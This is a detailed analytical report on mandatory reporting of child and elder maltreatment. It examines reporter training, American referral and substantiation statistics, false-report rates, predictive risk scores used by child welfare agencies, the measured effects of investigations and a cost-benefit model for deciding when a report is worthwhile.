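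The trial did not measure whether anyone reported suspected maltreatment. A worker can know how sure she must be and whom to call, but still miss a sign of abuse, such as a quiet boy flinching when his uncle arrives. In a later trial, attitudes improved by 0.67 standard deviations with iLookOut and by 0.54 in the comparison group, according to *Mandatory Reporting of Child Maltreatment* (2024), an annotated bibliography from the National Children's Advocacy Center. The comparison group therefore improved about 80% as much without the course.

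Veeva's *iLookOut for Child Abuse*, a trial registry entry, describes a plan to randomly assign about 1,300 childcare sites in southern Maine to iLookOut, standard training or no training. The main measure is the number of reports that lead either to a confirmed finding or to a recommendation of services such as therapy or help with food. This is a much better test than a questionnaire, because training that only made staff more nervous would add few such reports.

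Surveys of practising staff have examined whether those with more training are more likely to file reports, but they did not assign the training at random. *Association of child abuse and neglect training with filing reports of concern* found that staff who attended more days of training between 2016 and 2018 were more likely to have filed a report in those years. The training may have led to the reports, but staff who had just seen a worrying case may instead have sought out a course, or clinics with many such cases may have sent their staff on one.

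### Why people stay silent

Training in the signs of abuse does not help people who already recognise them, such as the practical nurses in Alabama who reported none of the mistreated patients they had seen. A direct line to the agency, bypassing their supervisors, would probably have helped these nurses more than training.

The same gap appears in dentistry. *Reasons for reported suspicion of child maltreatment*, a study of public dental staff in Norway, notes that the gap between suspecting maltreatment and reporting it seems to persist despite decades of research into what stops dental staff from reporting. Some of that gap is harmless, since a dentist with a very faint suspicion may be right not to act on it. Some of it may come from misreading the law. A paediatrician who believes the law requires a 50 percent chance of abuse may stay silent at 40 percent without being afraid of anyone.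 The Michigan model would presumably count this as a preference, but an hour of teaching about the threshold might change it.

Past experience of reporting also affects what people do the next time. *Mandated reporters’ experiences with reporting child maltreatment* (McTavish, Kimber and colleagues, 2017) combines interviews and other qualitative research on what reporting had been like. The researchers had first looked for studies of whether mandatory reporting works, but none met their criteria. Negative experiences appeared in 73 percent of the articles and positive ones in 14 percent. Some reporters described damage to their relationship with a patient in therapy, and some described the death of a child after the authorities had removed the child from the family.

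These percentages count articles, so they do not mean that 73 percent of reporters had a bad experience. If only one reporter in twenty had ever had a bad experience, and each article drew on 25 interviews, about 72 percent of the articles would still include at least one. Nearly every article should likewise include a good experience if good ones are at all common. Only 14 percent did, which suggests either that good experiences are rare or that researchers studying obstacles did not ask about them.

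A survey of more than a thousand American school staff supports the second explanation. In a paper based on the survey, the American Federation of Teachers, a teachers' union, argues that mandatory reporting may do more harm than good and calls for "mandated support" for families instead (AFT 2025). But 43.9 percent of the staff viewed their experience of reporting positively and 28.9 percent negatively, according to AEI's *No, Teachers Shouldn't Decrease Referrals to Child Protective Services*, a reply from a think tank that opposes the union's conclusion. The respondents were not a representative sample, so the true balance could be different. Even so, colleagues will ask the staff who viewed their experience negatively whether reporting is worthwhile.

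The remedy depends on why an observer does not report. Protection from retaliation helps someone who fears for her job, but not a therapist who expects her patient to stop coming. The therapist might explain at the first session what she would have to report, and make the call with the patient in the room if that is safe. A clear statement that the duty is their own may help staff who defer to a supervisor. One of the largest changes in attitude among the iLookOut participants was toward accepting that the duty applies even if their supervisor disagrees. They also became more confident that the agency would respond effectively, although the course gave them no detailed evidence that it would. That confidence is unlikely to last if the agency disappoints them.

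### Telling reporters what happened

A teacher who reports a child and hears nothing may conclude that nobody did anything, even if a social worker visited the next day. In Norway the child welfare service has to respond to designated reporters, but researchers studying dental staff there knew of no earlier work on how well it does so. Feedback could in principle make observers more willing to report and better at recognising mistreatment. A reporter who learns that the family received help has a reason to call again, and one who learns that a mark was a skin condition may recognise the condition next time.

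A teacher would learn slowly from the results of her own reports. If she makes five in her career and investigators substantiate about one in five, as they do for teachers overall, she can expect to hear of one confirmed case. A school could learn much faster by collecting the results of all its reports and discussing them with staff every year.

Feedback can also mislead reporters. A teacher who hears four times that a report was "unsubstantiated" may decide that she is too suspicious, even though in some of those cases the abuse was real and the evidence had gone. She also hears nothing about the children she decided not to report. If she reports only when she is certain, almost all her reports will be right, and she may never discover how many children she missed. The agency could correct for this by telling the school when a current or former pupil is found to have been abused, and which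 signs staff might have noticed earlier. Privacy rules may prevent it from giving details, but it could usually say whether someone visited and whether the family accepted help.

### Finding out which failure a scheme has

Before paying for training or new protections, the people who run a scheme can check which failure they are dealing with:

- Give staff written cases, including some innocent ones, and ask how likely mistreatment is and whether they would report. Low estimates for the real cases point to poor recognition. High estimates followed by "no" point to silence or to a misunderstanding of the threshold. Staff will do better on paper than at work, where nobody has picked out the signs for them.
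- Ask staff anonymously how many cases they suspected in the past year and how many they reported, and separate the answers by rank. A junior group that suspects many cases and reports few probably has a problem with the people above it.
- Take injuries that came to light some other way, such as through a hospital, and read the earlier notes. If the notes mention a worry that nobody passed on, someone kept silent. If they mention none, staff probably missed the signs, though a member of staff who caused the injury would also leave them out.
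- Compare schools, wards or branches that serve similar people. Where more reports go with a larger share confirmed, the difference is probably skill. Where the confirmed share falls as reports rise, it is more likely to be willingness.
- Let staff in a few places report directly to the agency, without a supervisor's approval and without any new training. If true reports rise within weeks, the staff already knew what they were seeing.

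## Screening reports and estimating how many are false

When staff become more willing to report, the agency has to decide which of the extra reports to follow up. American child protection agencies make this decision more than four million times a year, often within minutes, using the caller's account and any records they already have on the family.

### From 4.37 million referrals to 532,000 victims

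The latest edition of *Child Maltreatment*, the Children's Bureau's annual federal report, came out on 16 January 2026 and covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's summary, agencies received about 4.37 million referrals, the federal term for allegations that reach an agency. They screened in 47.1 percent of these, or 2.06 million, and found 532,228 children to be victims.

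The last figure is 12 percent of the first, but that is not the share of referrals that are true, because one referral can concern several children. In 2023, 4.4 million referrals covered about 7.8 million children, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*. The 4.37 million is also an estimate, because a few states do not supply the number of calls they screen out. Without estimates for the missing calls, the total is 4,087,496, the figure in the Child Welfare League of America's fact sheet *The Nation's Children* (2026). With that total, the share screened in would be 50 percent.

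The federal data also show what happened to the children in the reports that agencies screened in.

| Outcome, fiscal year 2024 | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Found to be a victim | 15.8% |
| Unsubstantiated | 56.2% |
| Alternative response | 13.9% |
| No maltreatment alleged | 11.8% |
| Other | 2.2% |

In an "alternative response", the agency assesses the family and offers services if the parents agree, but makes no finding on whether abuse or neglect occurred. These children therefore can't be counted as victims, even if they were maltreated. The children with no alleged maltreatment include siblings, because some states look at every child in a family. Investigators confirmed maltreatment for about 22 percent of the children on whom they reached a finding, a total that excludes these groups and the "other" cases.

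### Why the rest are not all false

Agencies screen out a referral if the caller describes nothing that the law counts as maltreatment, if another agency should handle it, or if there is too little information to act on. A neighbour who hears a child screaming every night may be right about the abuse but unable to give the agency the family's name. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculated from Californian records for 2014 to 2019 that most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated. Some of those earlier reports may have been about something trivial, with the abuse starting later, but probably not all of them were.

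The threshold for screening in a referral also changes. Agencies screened in 57.6 percent of referrals in 2017, ten percentage points more than in 2024. Until July 2023, Nebraska accepted every report from a medical professional about a child aged five or under. An equally accurate report from a clinic about a bruised toddler might therefore have led to a visit that June but not that August.

Whether an investigation substantiates a report depends on how much proof the state requires. New York used to require "some credible evidence" and now requires "a fair preponderance of the evidence", so a worker who thinks neglect is a little less likely than not can no longer substantiate it. Texas now counts neglect only if the parent showed "blatant disregard" for the consequences and the child was harmed or in immediate danger. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect in a separate system, which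 the national figures leave out. That system received 176,496 reports in 2024, while the one the figures include received 41,070. Maine finds 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey finds 1.2. Differences in how parents behave could hardly explain that gap.

Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, point out that reports have risen over time while confirmed cases have fallen, which counts against the idea that observers have stopped reporting. But stricter standards of proof would produce the same pattern.

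Many unsubstantiated reports concern a family that needs help but has not mistreated anyone. For example, a teacher might report a boy who comes to school hungry and without a coat, and the investigator might find that his mother has just lost her job. According to CWLA, 583,698 children whom agencies had not found to be victims received services in 2024, about twice the number of victims who did. Some states have set up "warmlines" to take calls about poverty, so that a teacher can get the boy a coat without starting an investigation.

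Several studies cited by Child Welfare Monitor found that a report predicts later reports and a child's development almost as well as a substantiated report does. The blog, which is wary of efforts to scale back child protection, treats this as a sign that investigators miss a lot of real maltreatment. Another possible explanation is that poverty and addiction make a second report likely whether or not the first was true. NCCPR's *False Allegations*, from an advocacy group on the other side of the argument, accepts that agencies clear some guilty families but says they also repeatedly label innocent ones guilty. If agencies make both kinds of error, the true share could be above or below 22 percent.

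### Mistakes and lies

Canada has the best measurements of deliberately false reports. *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate* (Trocmé and Bala, 2005) used a 1998 survey of investigations in 51 child welfare areas, chosen to represent the country. Four percent of the investigations appeared to stem from an intentionally false allegation, according to a summary by the Department of Justice Canada. A 2008 round of the survey covered an estimated 174,411 investigations. The Canadian Child Welfare Research Portal reports that 35 percent of them were unsubstantiated but began with a report made in good faith, and that the 1998 rate was similar. Together, the two surveys suggest about nine unconfirmed good-faith reports for every detected lie.

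Only about 2 percent of reports from custodial parents, the parents a child lives with after a separation, were lies. The rate was far higher for anonymous callers.

These rates rest on what child protection workers believed about the caller's motives. A worker may mistake an anxious grandmother for a liar, and may be especially quick to suspect an anonymous caller, whom nobody can question again. A successful lie is recorded as a substantiated report, so it isn't counted as false. The American figures are much less informative. In 2019, agencies classed 0.0 percent of outcomes as intentionally false, according to College of DuPage's *Child Maltreatment 2019*. Allowing for rounding, that is fewer than one in 2,000, compared with one in 25 in Canada. American agencies probably seldom use the category, since an eightyfold difference in honesty is unlikely.

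Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before fiscal year 2024. Referrals then fell by about 6 percent in Texas and 10 percent in Arkansas. In Virginia, 11.6 percent of people who reported abuse or neglect in 2024 were anonymous, according to the Virginia Department of Social Services' *CPS Fact Sheet SFY2024*. If the share was similar in Texas and Arkansas before the bans, many anonymous callers may have decided not to report rather than give their names, although other changes could have reduced referrals too.

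A ban on anonymous reports stops some spiteful ex-partners, but also the neighbour who is afraid of the man next door. An agency could instead take the caller's name and keep it from the family. Someone who wants to harass his ex-wife would then have to give his name to the officials he is lying to, and the neighbour would have some protection unless the man next door can guess who called.

### The arithmetic of a rare problem

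Even if nobody lied, most reports could be false, because most children are not mistreated. Suppose that 2 percent of 100,000 children are mistreated, and that observers report 40 percent of those children and only 3 percent of the others. They make 800 true reports about the 2,000 mistreated children and 2,940 false ones about the other 98,000. Precision, the share of reports that are true, is then 800 out of 3,740, or 21 percent.

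If a share *p* of children are mistreated, and observers report a share *s* of those children and a share *f* of other children, precision is *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the table, *p* stays at 2 percent while *s* and *f* vary.

| Observers | *s* | *f* | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original duty | 40% | 3% | 800 | 2,940 | 21% |
| Wider duty | 45% | 5% | 900 | 4,900 | 16% |
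| No mistreated child missed | 100% | 3% | 2,000 | 2,940 | 40% |
| Fewer mistakes | 40% | 1% | 800 | 980 | 45% |

Raising *s* by one percentage point adds 20 true reports, while raising *f* by one point adds 980 false ones. Observers who missed nobody would therefore still make more false reports than true ones, and reducing false reports improves precision more than finding every case does.

The wider duty finds 100 more mistreated children and adds 1,960 false reports. Only one in 21 of the additional reports is true, though overall precision falls just from 21 percent to 16 percent. If every report led to an investigation, the change would be worthwhile only if missing a mistreated child did roughly twenty times as much harm as a needless investigation, or more.

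Agencies do not investigate every report. If this one screens in 75 percent of the true reports and 40 percent of the false ones, then under the original duty it investigates reports about 600 mistreated children and 1,176 others. That is about 47 percent of all reports, close to the national share, and precision rises to 34 percent of the reports investigated. The agency also screens out reports about 200 mistreated children.

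Under the wider duty, the same screening would produce 2,635 investigations instead of 1,776. If the agency cannot hire anyone and drops the surplus at random, it investigates only about 455 mistreated children, down from 600. A legislature that widens the duty without paying for more investigators could therefore reduce the number of mistreated children who get a visit. An agency that dropped the weakest reports first would do better, but only to the extent that its screeners could identify them.

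Precision also depends heavily on how common mistreatment is among the children the observers see. If 10 percent of 100,000 children were mistreated, the observers in the first row would make 4,000 true reports and 2,700 false ones, a precision of 60 percent, with no more skill than before. A doctor in a hospital that treats injured babies sees a group something like this, whereas mistreatment is rarer among the ordinary children a neighbour sees playing in the street.

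### Who makes the most accurate reports

Professionals made 70.9 percent of American reports in 2023, including 21.1 percent from school staff and 11.2 percent from medical staff. Relatives, neighbours and other nonprofessionals made 14.8 percent, and the rest came from unclassified sources. Anonymous callers and school staff have drawn the most scrutiny, according to *Different Reporters, Different Futures?* (2026), a study of what happens to children and parents after reports from different sources. Critics worry that anonymous callers may act out of malice and that school staff report too much.

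An earlier study, *Does a child maltreatment report source predict differences*, compared the immediate and later outcomes of reports. Investigators were more likely to substantiate a professional's report, and the child was more likely to enter foster care soon afterwards. The rates were much higher for police, medical and social services staff than for other sources. But in the longer run, children reported by professionals were no more likely to enter foster care than children reported by relatives or neighbours, and they were slightly less likely to be reported again.

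This suggests that relatives and neighbours were often right that a family was in trouble, even when they had no evidence. A doctor can supply evidence such as an X-ray that a worried grandmother can't, and investigators may also give more weight to the doctor's word, so the gap in substantiation probably exaggerates the gap in accuracy. But the later results could also mean that the children reported by professionals were at higher risk to begin with, and that services or removal lowered their risk to the level of the others.

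*Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* covers 285,329 investigations of suspected physical abuse of children under five between 2014 and 2023. Investigators substantiated physical abuse in 31 percent of the cases with an available finding. Half the cases with data on services led to some kind of service, and 18 percent led to foster care. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of a substantiated finding were 2.6 times as high for infants as for children aged one to four.

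The 31 percent figure is not directly comparable with the one in five for teachers, whose reports cover older children and every kind of maltreatment. The 31 percent also includes only findings of physical abuse, so a case in which the investigator confirmed neglect instead would count as unconfirmed.

Even these records are noisy. The researchers removed four states, which held almost a third of the original records, because investigations for physical abuse had suddenly jumped there, apparently because officials were recording newborns' exposure to drugs as physical abuse. Among the remaining states, Tennessee had the highest rate, with 243.9 investigations per 10,000, and Missouri had the lowest, with 5.7. This forty-fold difference must be due in large part to how states classify cases, so it would be rash to use these figures to rank Missouri's doctors against Tennessee's.

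### Sorting reports with a risk score

Some agencies now give their staff a computer-generated score to help them choose which cases need attention. The tool that Grimon and Mills studied uses past child welfare records to score each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files. The tool uses a form of logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

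Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a risk score in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, they randomly varied whether supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny during investigations. Supervisors make this decision after the hotline has decided whether to screen a call in or out. When supervisors had the score, children with the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for other children. Later maltreatment referrals fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

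The score predicts removal, as Baron explained in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, so a supervisor who removes a child because of a high score makes the prediction come true. The rise in foster care is therefore not evidence that the score was right. The fall in later referrals is more encouraging, but some of it could have happened simply because children in foster care have less contact with the parents who might have prompted another report.

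Grimon and Mills avoided most of this problem by using hospital records. In their trial, apparently in Colorado, teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could look up the score for a random set of families among 4,681 referrals. Children in those families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no larger a share of families. Injury admissions are fairly rare, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is in the hoped-for direction. The result resembles the one at the more skilled of the invented schools.

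The teams' notes suggest that they spent less effort searching the files and more considering whether the new allegation marked a change in the family's circumstances. They did not simply investigate the children with high scores, and simulations indicated that teams with the score made better decisions than they would have by following the score alone.

A third study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found much weaker effects in a western county where a technical fault let staff see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In the mornings, staff screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more families to the gentler assessment track. Decisions about high-risk referrals did not change, and the effects faded over time. An agency that buys such a tool could easily see an improvement in the first few months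 and little afterwards.

### Objections to the scores

Concern about racial bias has done the most to slow adoption. If agencies used to remove Black children too readily, a score trained to predict removals will reproduce that bias. The longest record comes from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh and has used a score in screening since August 2016. Before then, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child than one about a white child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates that the score reduced this gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals by 1.7 points, or about half.

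They also found fewer errors of both kinds, for both Black and white children. However, they defined errors by whether the child was later removed, which assumes that the agency's removals were correct. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial and is an author of both this study and the one about morning meetings, so evidence from people with no stake in the tools is especially valuable. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Where agencies adopted scores, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poorer children and those at high risk.

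The source of the data may put poorer families at a disadvantage. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) raises the concern that scores may count against people who have asked the government for help. A mother treated for depression at a public clinic may have a record that the score can use, while one who paid a private therapist does not.

How much this matters depends on whether staff can overrule the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research that found the Allegheny score alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the tool was not designed to work alone. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the tool's fairness depends on staff having the time and confidence to disagree with it. There is some evidence that they do.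 When a fault in the Allegheny tool temporarily produced wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones.

Screeners must by law decide whether the current report alleges maltreatment, but the score in Haim and Vaithianathan's county does not use the current allegation. If a doctor reports a baby with a broken arm whose parents have no record with any agency, the score may well be low because there is no history to raise it, and a screener who trusted it would make a serious mistake.

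The federal government nevertheless wants more states to use these tools. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), describes the manual checklists that most agencies rely on as slow and poor at prediction. An internal ACF report concludes that the tools' benefits outweigh their risks, but warns that scores cannot replace a strong workforce, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

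Families have little chance to correct a score. In a 2022 investigation, the Associated Press found that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers were not allowed to know theirs. If past referrals count toward the score, an ex-husband who makes three malicious calls could raise the score that staff see when a fourth call comes in, and the mother would have no way to point out that his calls had raised it.

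## Deciding when a report does more harm than good

Allegheny County's risk score also let economists test whether an investigation helps the child. When a referral scores 18 or more out of 20 and a child under sixteen lives in the household, the county's software sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor changes it, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Families with almost the same predicted risk can fall on either side of that cutoff.

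### What an investigation does for the child

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above the threshold with children just below it. In the two months after the referral, the children just above it had fewer injuries and received more preventive health care. These effects were similar across sex, race and age. Parents just above the threshold were also more likely to go to jail.

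The two groups should be alike on average except for the default, as with the cutoff dates for starting school. Simply comparing investigated families with others would give much weaker evidence, because agencies investigate the families that worry them most. Children in those families would probably have more injuries even if every visit helped.

In the tool's early years, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the high-risk defaults, and screeners also choose to investigate some families below the line, so the gap between the two groups understates the effect of an investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 1,000 children just below the line have an injury and 50 of every 1,000 just above it, and that the default raises the number of investigations in each group of 1,000 from 500 to 750. If the default affects injuries only by causing investigations, the 250 extra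 investigations prevented ten injuries, or 40 per 1,000 extra investigations. That assumption is reasonable here because the investigators never see the score.

State law gives investigators 60 days to finish, so most of the gain measured over two months falls in a period when a caseworker may still be visiting. Parents might watch a toddler more closely while they expect a visit and relax afterwards, so the two-month result cannot show whether the gain lasts. Some parents might also hide an injury instead of taking the child to a doctor, which would reduce the number of treated injuries without making the child safer. The rise in preventive care suggests that families were not avoiding doctors altogether, though a parent can take a child to a check-up and still hide a burn.

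The result also applies to a particular group of families. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every allegation that meets its definition of abuse, so the default affects only other referrals, which mostly concern neglect. The families near the line also have high predicted risk, and a visit might do much less for a low-risk family whose neighbour misunderstood an argument.

The Colorado trial suggests that the benefit of additional investigations depends on how well the agency already chooses which cases to investigate. Grimon and Mills looked at children with the highest score whom the teams had decided not to investigate. These children's later harm, measured from hospital records, was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average where the teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above where they had. A rule requiring investigation might well have helped the first group, but would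 have added little for the second.

Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey interpret the rise in jailing as a sign that investigations uncover crime in the home. Jailing a father who breaks bones may protect his child, but some children may lose a mother whose offence did them no harm. The analysis suggests that the health gains came from the investigation itself, not from jailing parents or placing children in foster care. If so, an agency could perhaps keep most of the gain while separating fewer children from their parents.

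Injury counts leave out what the visits are like for the family. Human Rights Watch describes Adaline, a mother of five children aged one to ten. A caseworker took them out of class for questioning, came to the home unannounced and strip-searched them for signs of abuse. Adaline said her youngest began screaming at the sight of anyone with a badge. *The Hidden Pain of Family Policing* (2025), a law article that draws on parents' words, describes emotional, social and physical harm at every stage from surveillance to the permanent loss of parental rights.

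Even a short investigation can separate a family. Children's Rights' *Pete Buttigieg's Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations* recounts how police and a caseworker told the former US transportation secretary that he could not be alone with his four-year-old twins. The children spent the night with their grandparents, and the allegations proved unfounded. Personal accounts like this one, some of them chosen by campaigners, are good evidence that such harm happens but not of how often it does.

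### People who stay away from help

The Allegheny comparison includes only families that someone had already reported, so it cannot show whether mothers stop seeing their doctors because the doctors might report them, which is one of the harms that critics fear most.

Interviews suggest that fear of being reported keeps some mothers away from services. Researchers in five high-income countries have interviewed more than 800 parents and other carers about reporting. Most were mothers, many of whom used drugs or had violent partners. In about a third of the 35 articles on this research, carers said they avoided services for fear of a report, and in a fifth, they said they kept important information from professionals. But in 17 percent, the same fear made them take special care never to miss an appointment. These are shares of articles, not of families, and few of the studies set out to ask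 about mandatory reporting.

These accounts are compatible with the rise in preventive care in Allegheny County. A mother under investigation may take her son for a check-up because the caseworker will ask about it, while a neighbour who has heard about the investigation cancels her own appointment.

Fear of losing children also discourages some migrant families in Australia from disclosing domestic violence, according to Tarpey-Brown, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) in *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*. They reviewed 19 publications, most of which relied on accounts from parents or staff rather than children. One of the few quantitative studies, which followed 76,563 children in South Australia, found that those from culturally and linguistically diverse families were less likely than others to have contact with child protection up to the age of seven. Their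 parents' fear may therefore exceed the risk of losing their children, but families who hide violence out of fear would also have less contact with child protection.

India has one of the broadest reporting duties. A 2012 law requires anyone who suspects a sexual offence against a child to report it, and even therapists can be punished for failing to do so. The law counts everyone under eighteen as a child, so a seventeen-year-old who asks a nurse about contraception may be revealing an offence that the nurse must report. John, Mani and Jose (2026) argue in *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion* that the duty leads adolescents to avoid counselling and sexual health care.

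John and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a fourteen-year-old in Delhi who tells her therapist about ongoing sexual abuse and begs her to keep it secret. The therapist reports it, the police investigate, and the therapy ends abruptly. This is a weak example of a harmful report, because the girl was in danger and secrecy might have let the abuse continue. A stronger objection is that other girls hear what happened and never tell a therapist anything. The article is an opinion piece with no new data, so we can't tell from it how many girls stay silent for this reason.

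India's Supreme Court permitted anonymised reports in a 2022 case. An anonymous report may reassure a teenager who wants contraception, but it does little for a child whom the police need to find. To measure how much its new reporting duty deters young people from seeking help, England could count their visits to counselling and sexual health services before and after the duty takes effect, and compare the change with that in a neighbouring country.

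### Who bears the mistakes

Child protective services investigate about a third of American children before they turn eighteen, but more than half of Black children, according to *Should I Call Child Protection*, a guide for paediatric clinicians. Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in risk. Poverty makes maltreatment more likely, and Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan cite several studies in which racial gaps shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers accounted for income.

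Differences in risk do not explain all of the gap in screening between Black and white children. Before Allegheny County introduced its score, the gap was 11 points overall and 6 points among children with the same predicted risk. When the researchers compared children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, the gap was between 8.8 and 10.5 points. A Michigan study they cite found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference, so a reform aimed only at the hotline would leave most of it in place.

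These measurements begin once someone has called. There is less evidence on who decides to call, but several older studies found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to overlook it if the child was white. That pattern exposes some Black families to needless investigations and leaves some abused white children without help.

A general instruction to report less would reduce needless investigations but leave more children without help. Lane and Seltzer (2025) recommend standard clinical evaluations, supported by decision tools, and teaching doctors about racial bias. For instance, a hospital could order the same tests for every infant with a certain kind of fracture. They add that if it is ethical for doctors to err on the side of overreporting, the consequences must be distributed fairly.

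The Colorado trial offers some evidence that an agency can safely forgo some excess investigations. Teams that could see the risk score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, and Grimon and Mills found no detectable rise in harm. But the sample included fewer than 200 Black children, only 4 percent of the total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase.

### Guardianship and nursing homes

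A report about an older adult can also threaten her independence. An investigator who finds spoiled food and unpaid bills may conclude that she cannot look after herself. A court may then appoint a guardian, who can take over decisions about her money, medical care and home, and may move her into a nursing home. If a nephew was stealing from her, guardianship could stop the theft. But if she wanted above all to stay in her own house, she might reasonably have preferred to lose the money.

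Whether reporting does more good than harm is even less certain for adults than for children. Adult protective services accepted about 62 percent of reports for investigation in 2020, according to Kohn and colleagues. Some people who are reported would have needed a guardian or a nursing home anyway, so without a comparison like the one in Allegheny County, it is hard to tell how many guardianships and nursing home moves reports cause.

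Critics have warned since the 1980s that a duty to report may discourage victims and their carers from seeking help. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that most adult protective services staff strongly support the duty. These staff see people who were rescued because someone made a report, so their experience deserves some weight, but they are much less likely to meet a woman who stopped confiding in her doctor because of the duty.

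### Support instead of reports

The American Federation of Teachers argued for "mandated support" in 2025, asserting that "Reporting rarely helps protect children from harm" (quoted by AEI). A New Jersey task force also favoured support over reporting in January 2026.

The union's claim is too strong. The injury results from Allegheny County are good evidence that investigations help at least some high-risk children, and agencies can't investigate families they don't know about. But the union has a better case about reports that mainly describe poverty. Most children from poor families who enter the child welfare system do so because of neglect, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), and some, like the hungry boy without a coat, may not be neglected.

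There is causal evidence that money prevents some of these cases. Rittenhouse's *Income and Child Maltreatment* compares families whose babies were born just before and just after 1 January, because American tax law can give the first group a much larger refund in the child's first year. In twenty years of Californian records, an extra $1,000 for a low-income household reduced referrals over the child's first three years by about 3 percent. Investigations also fell by 3 percent and days in foster care by 8 percent, and the effects lasted until at least age eight. The pattern across different allegations and types of reporter suggests that maltreatment itself fell.

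This is an encouraging result for one payment, but 97 percent of referrals still occurred. If 1,000 families would otherwise have had 300 referrals, a programme costing $1 million would prevent about nine. The money would also buy food and pay rent, so referrals alone are not a fair measure of the programme. Still, payments of this size could not replace a system for finding children in danger.

Opponents of the union's proposal reply that a teacher knows only some of the facts and that the agency needs all of them. The Kilkenny case supports their argument. If everyone who knows some of the facts offers support but tells nobody, no one may ever see the pattern.

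But collecting every piece of information can also harm families. Past referrals can raise a family's risk score, so a minor worry that a teacher reports today may make an investigation more likely next year. An agency could accept low-level concerns without visiting the home each time, look for a pattern, and delete any concerns still unconfirmed after a set period. Parents would need a way to see and correct the entries, though this might be difficult where disclosure could endanger a child.

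The guide for paediatric clinicians takes a middle position, advising them to judge when the law requires a call and when a family needs help instead. That works only if there is help to offer. A clinic that stops reporting hungry children but has no food programme spares them an investigation without addressing their hunger.

Reporting a family does not guarantee help. Simon (2026) notes in *Post-Investigation Family Support* that nearly 40 percent of children receive preventive services after an investigation. Some of the others don't need services, but those who do may get nothing beyond the investigation.

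### When a report is worth making

A report is justified when it can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that mistreatment is occurring. If it is, the agency's response has a chance *q* of preventing harm *H*, but the report also causes the victim harm *r*, perhaps through retaliation or a frightening visit. If nobody is mistreating the person, the investigation causes harm *c*. A report is worth making if *p*(*qH* − *r*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. As long as *qH* exceeds *r*, *p* must be above *c* ÷ (*c* + *qH* − *r*).

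The table sets *H* at nine times *c*, the ratio that gave a 10 percent threshold earlier, and varies the quality of the response.

| Chance that the response works (*q*) | Harm to a real victim (*r*) | Net benefit if mistreatment is real | Report if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 25% | 1 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 10% | 1 | −0.1 | No chance is high enough |

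A paediatrician who waits for a 50 percent chance of abuse before reporting could therefore be reasonably guessing that the agency is poor. Good screening lowers the threshold for reporting, because fewer false reports lead to a visit.

Most mandated reporters are not allowed to make this calculation themselves, since the law requires them to report once they have reasonable suspicion. It is mainly useful to legislatures, voluntary reporters and professionals with some discretion, such as those who can use Wisconsin's best-interest exception. A legislature should apply it to the extra reports a new duty would bring in, whose precision may be far below the average.

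A legislature also has to count the people who avoid care because of a reporting duty. Suppose a new duty makes a clinic report 20 more families a year, five of them with a mistreated child. With the values in the third row, the five true reports do 17.5 units of good and the 15 false ones do 15 units of harm, leaving a gain of 2.5. If three other mothers then stop bringing their children to the clinic, and each family loses one unit as a result, the duty does more harm than good. No single doctor would see this, because each report would still look worthwhile on average.

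The answer changes when the victim is an adult who can decide for herself. Suppose a woman who understands the danger tells her doctor that her husband hits her, and asks the doctor not to report it. The abuse is almost certain, so *p* is close to 1, but she can refuse the agency's services. If there is a 20 percent chance that she accepts them, and they work half the time, *q* is 10 percent. With *r* at 1, the report does slightly more harm than good even though the abuse is real. If she agrees to the report and wants the services, *q* rises to 50 percent and the net benefit to 3.5.

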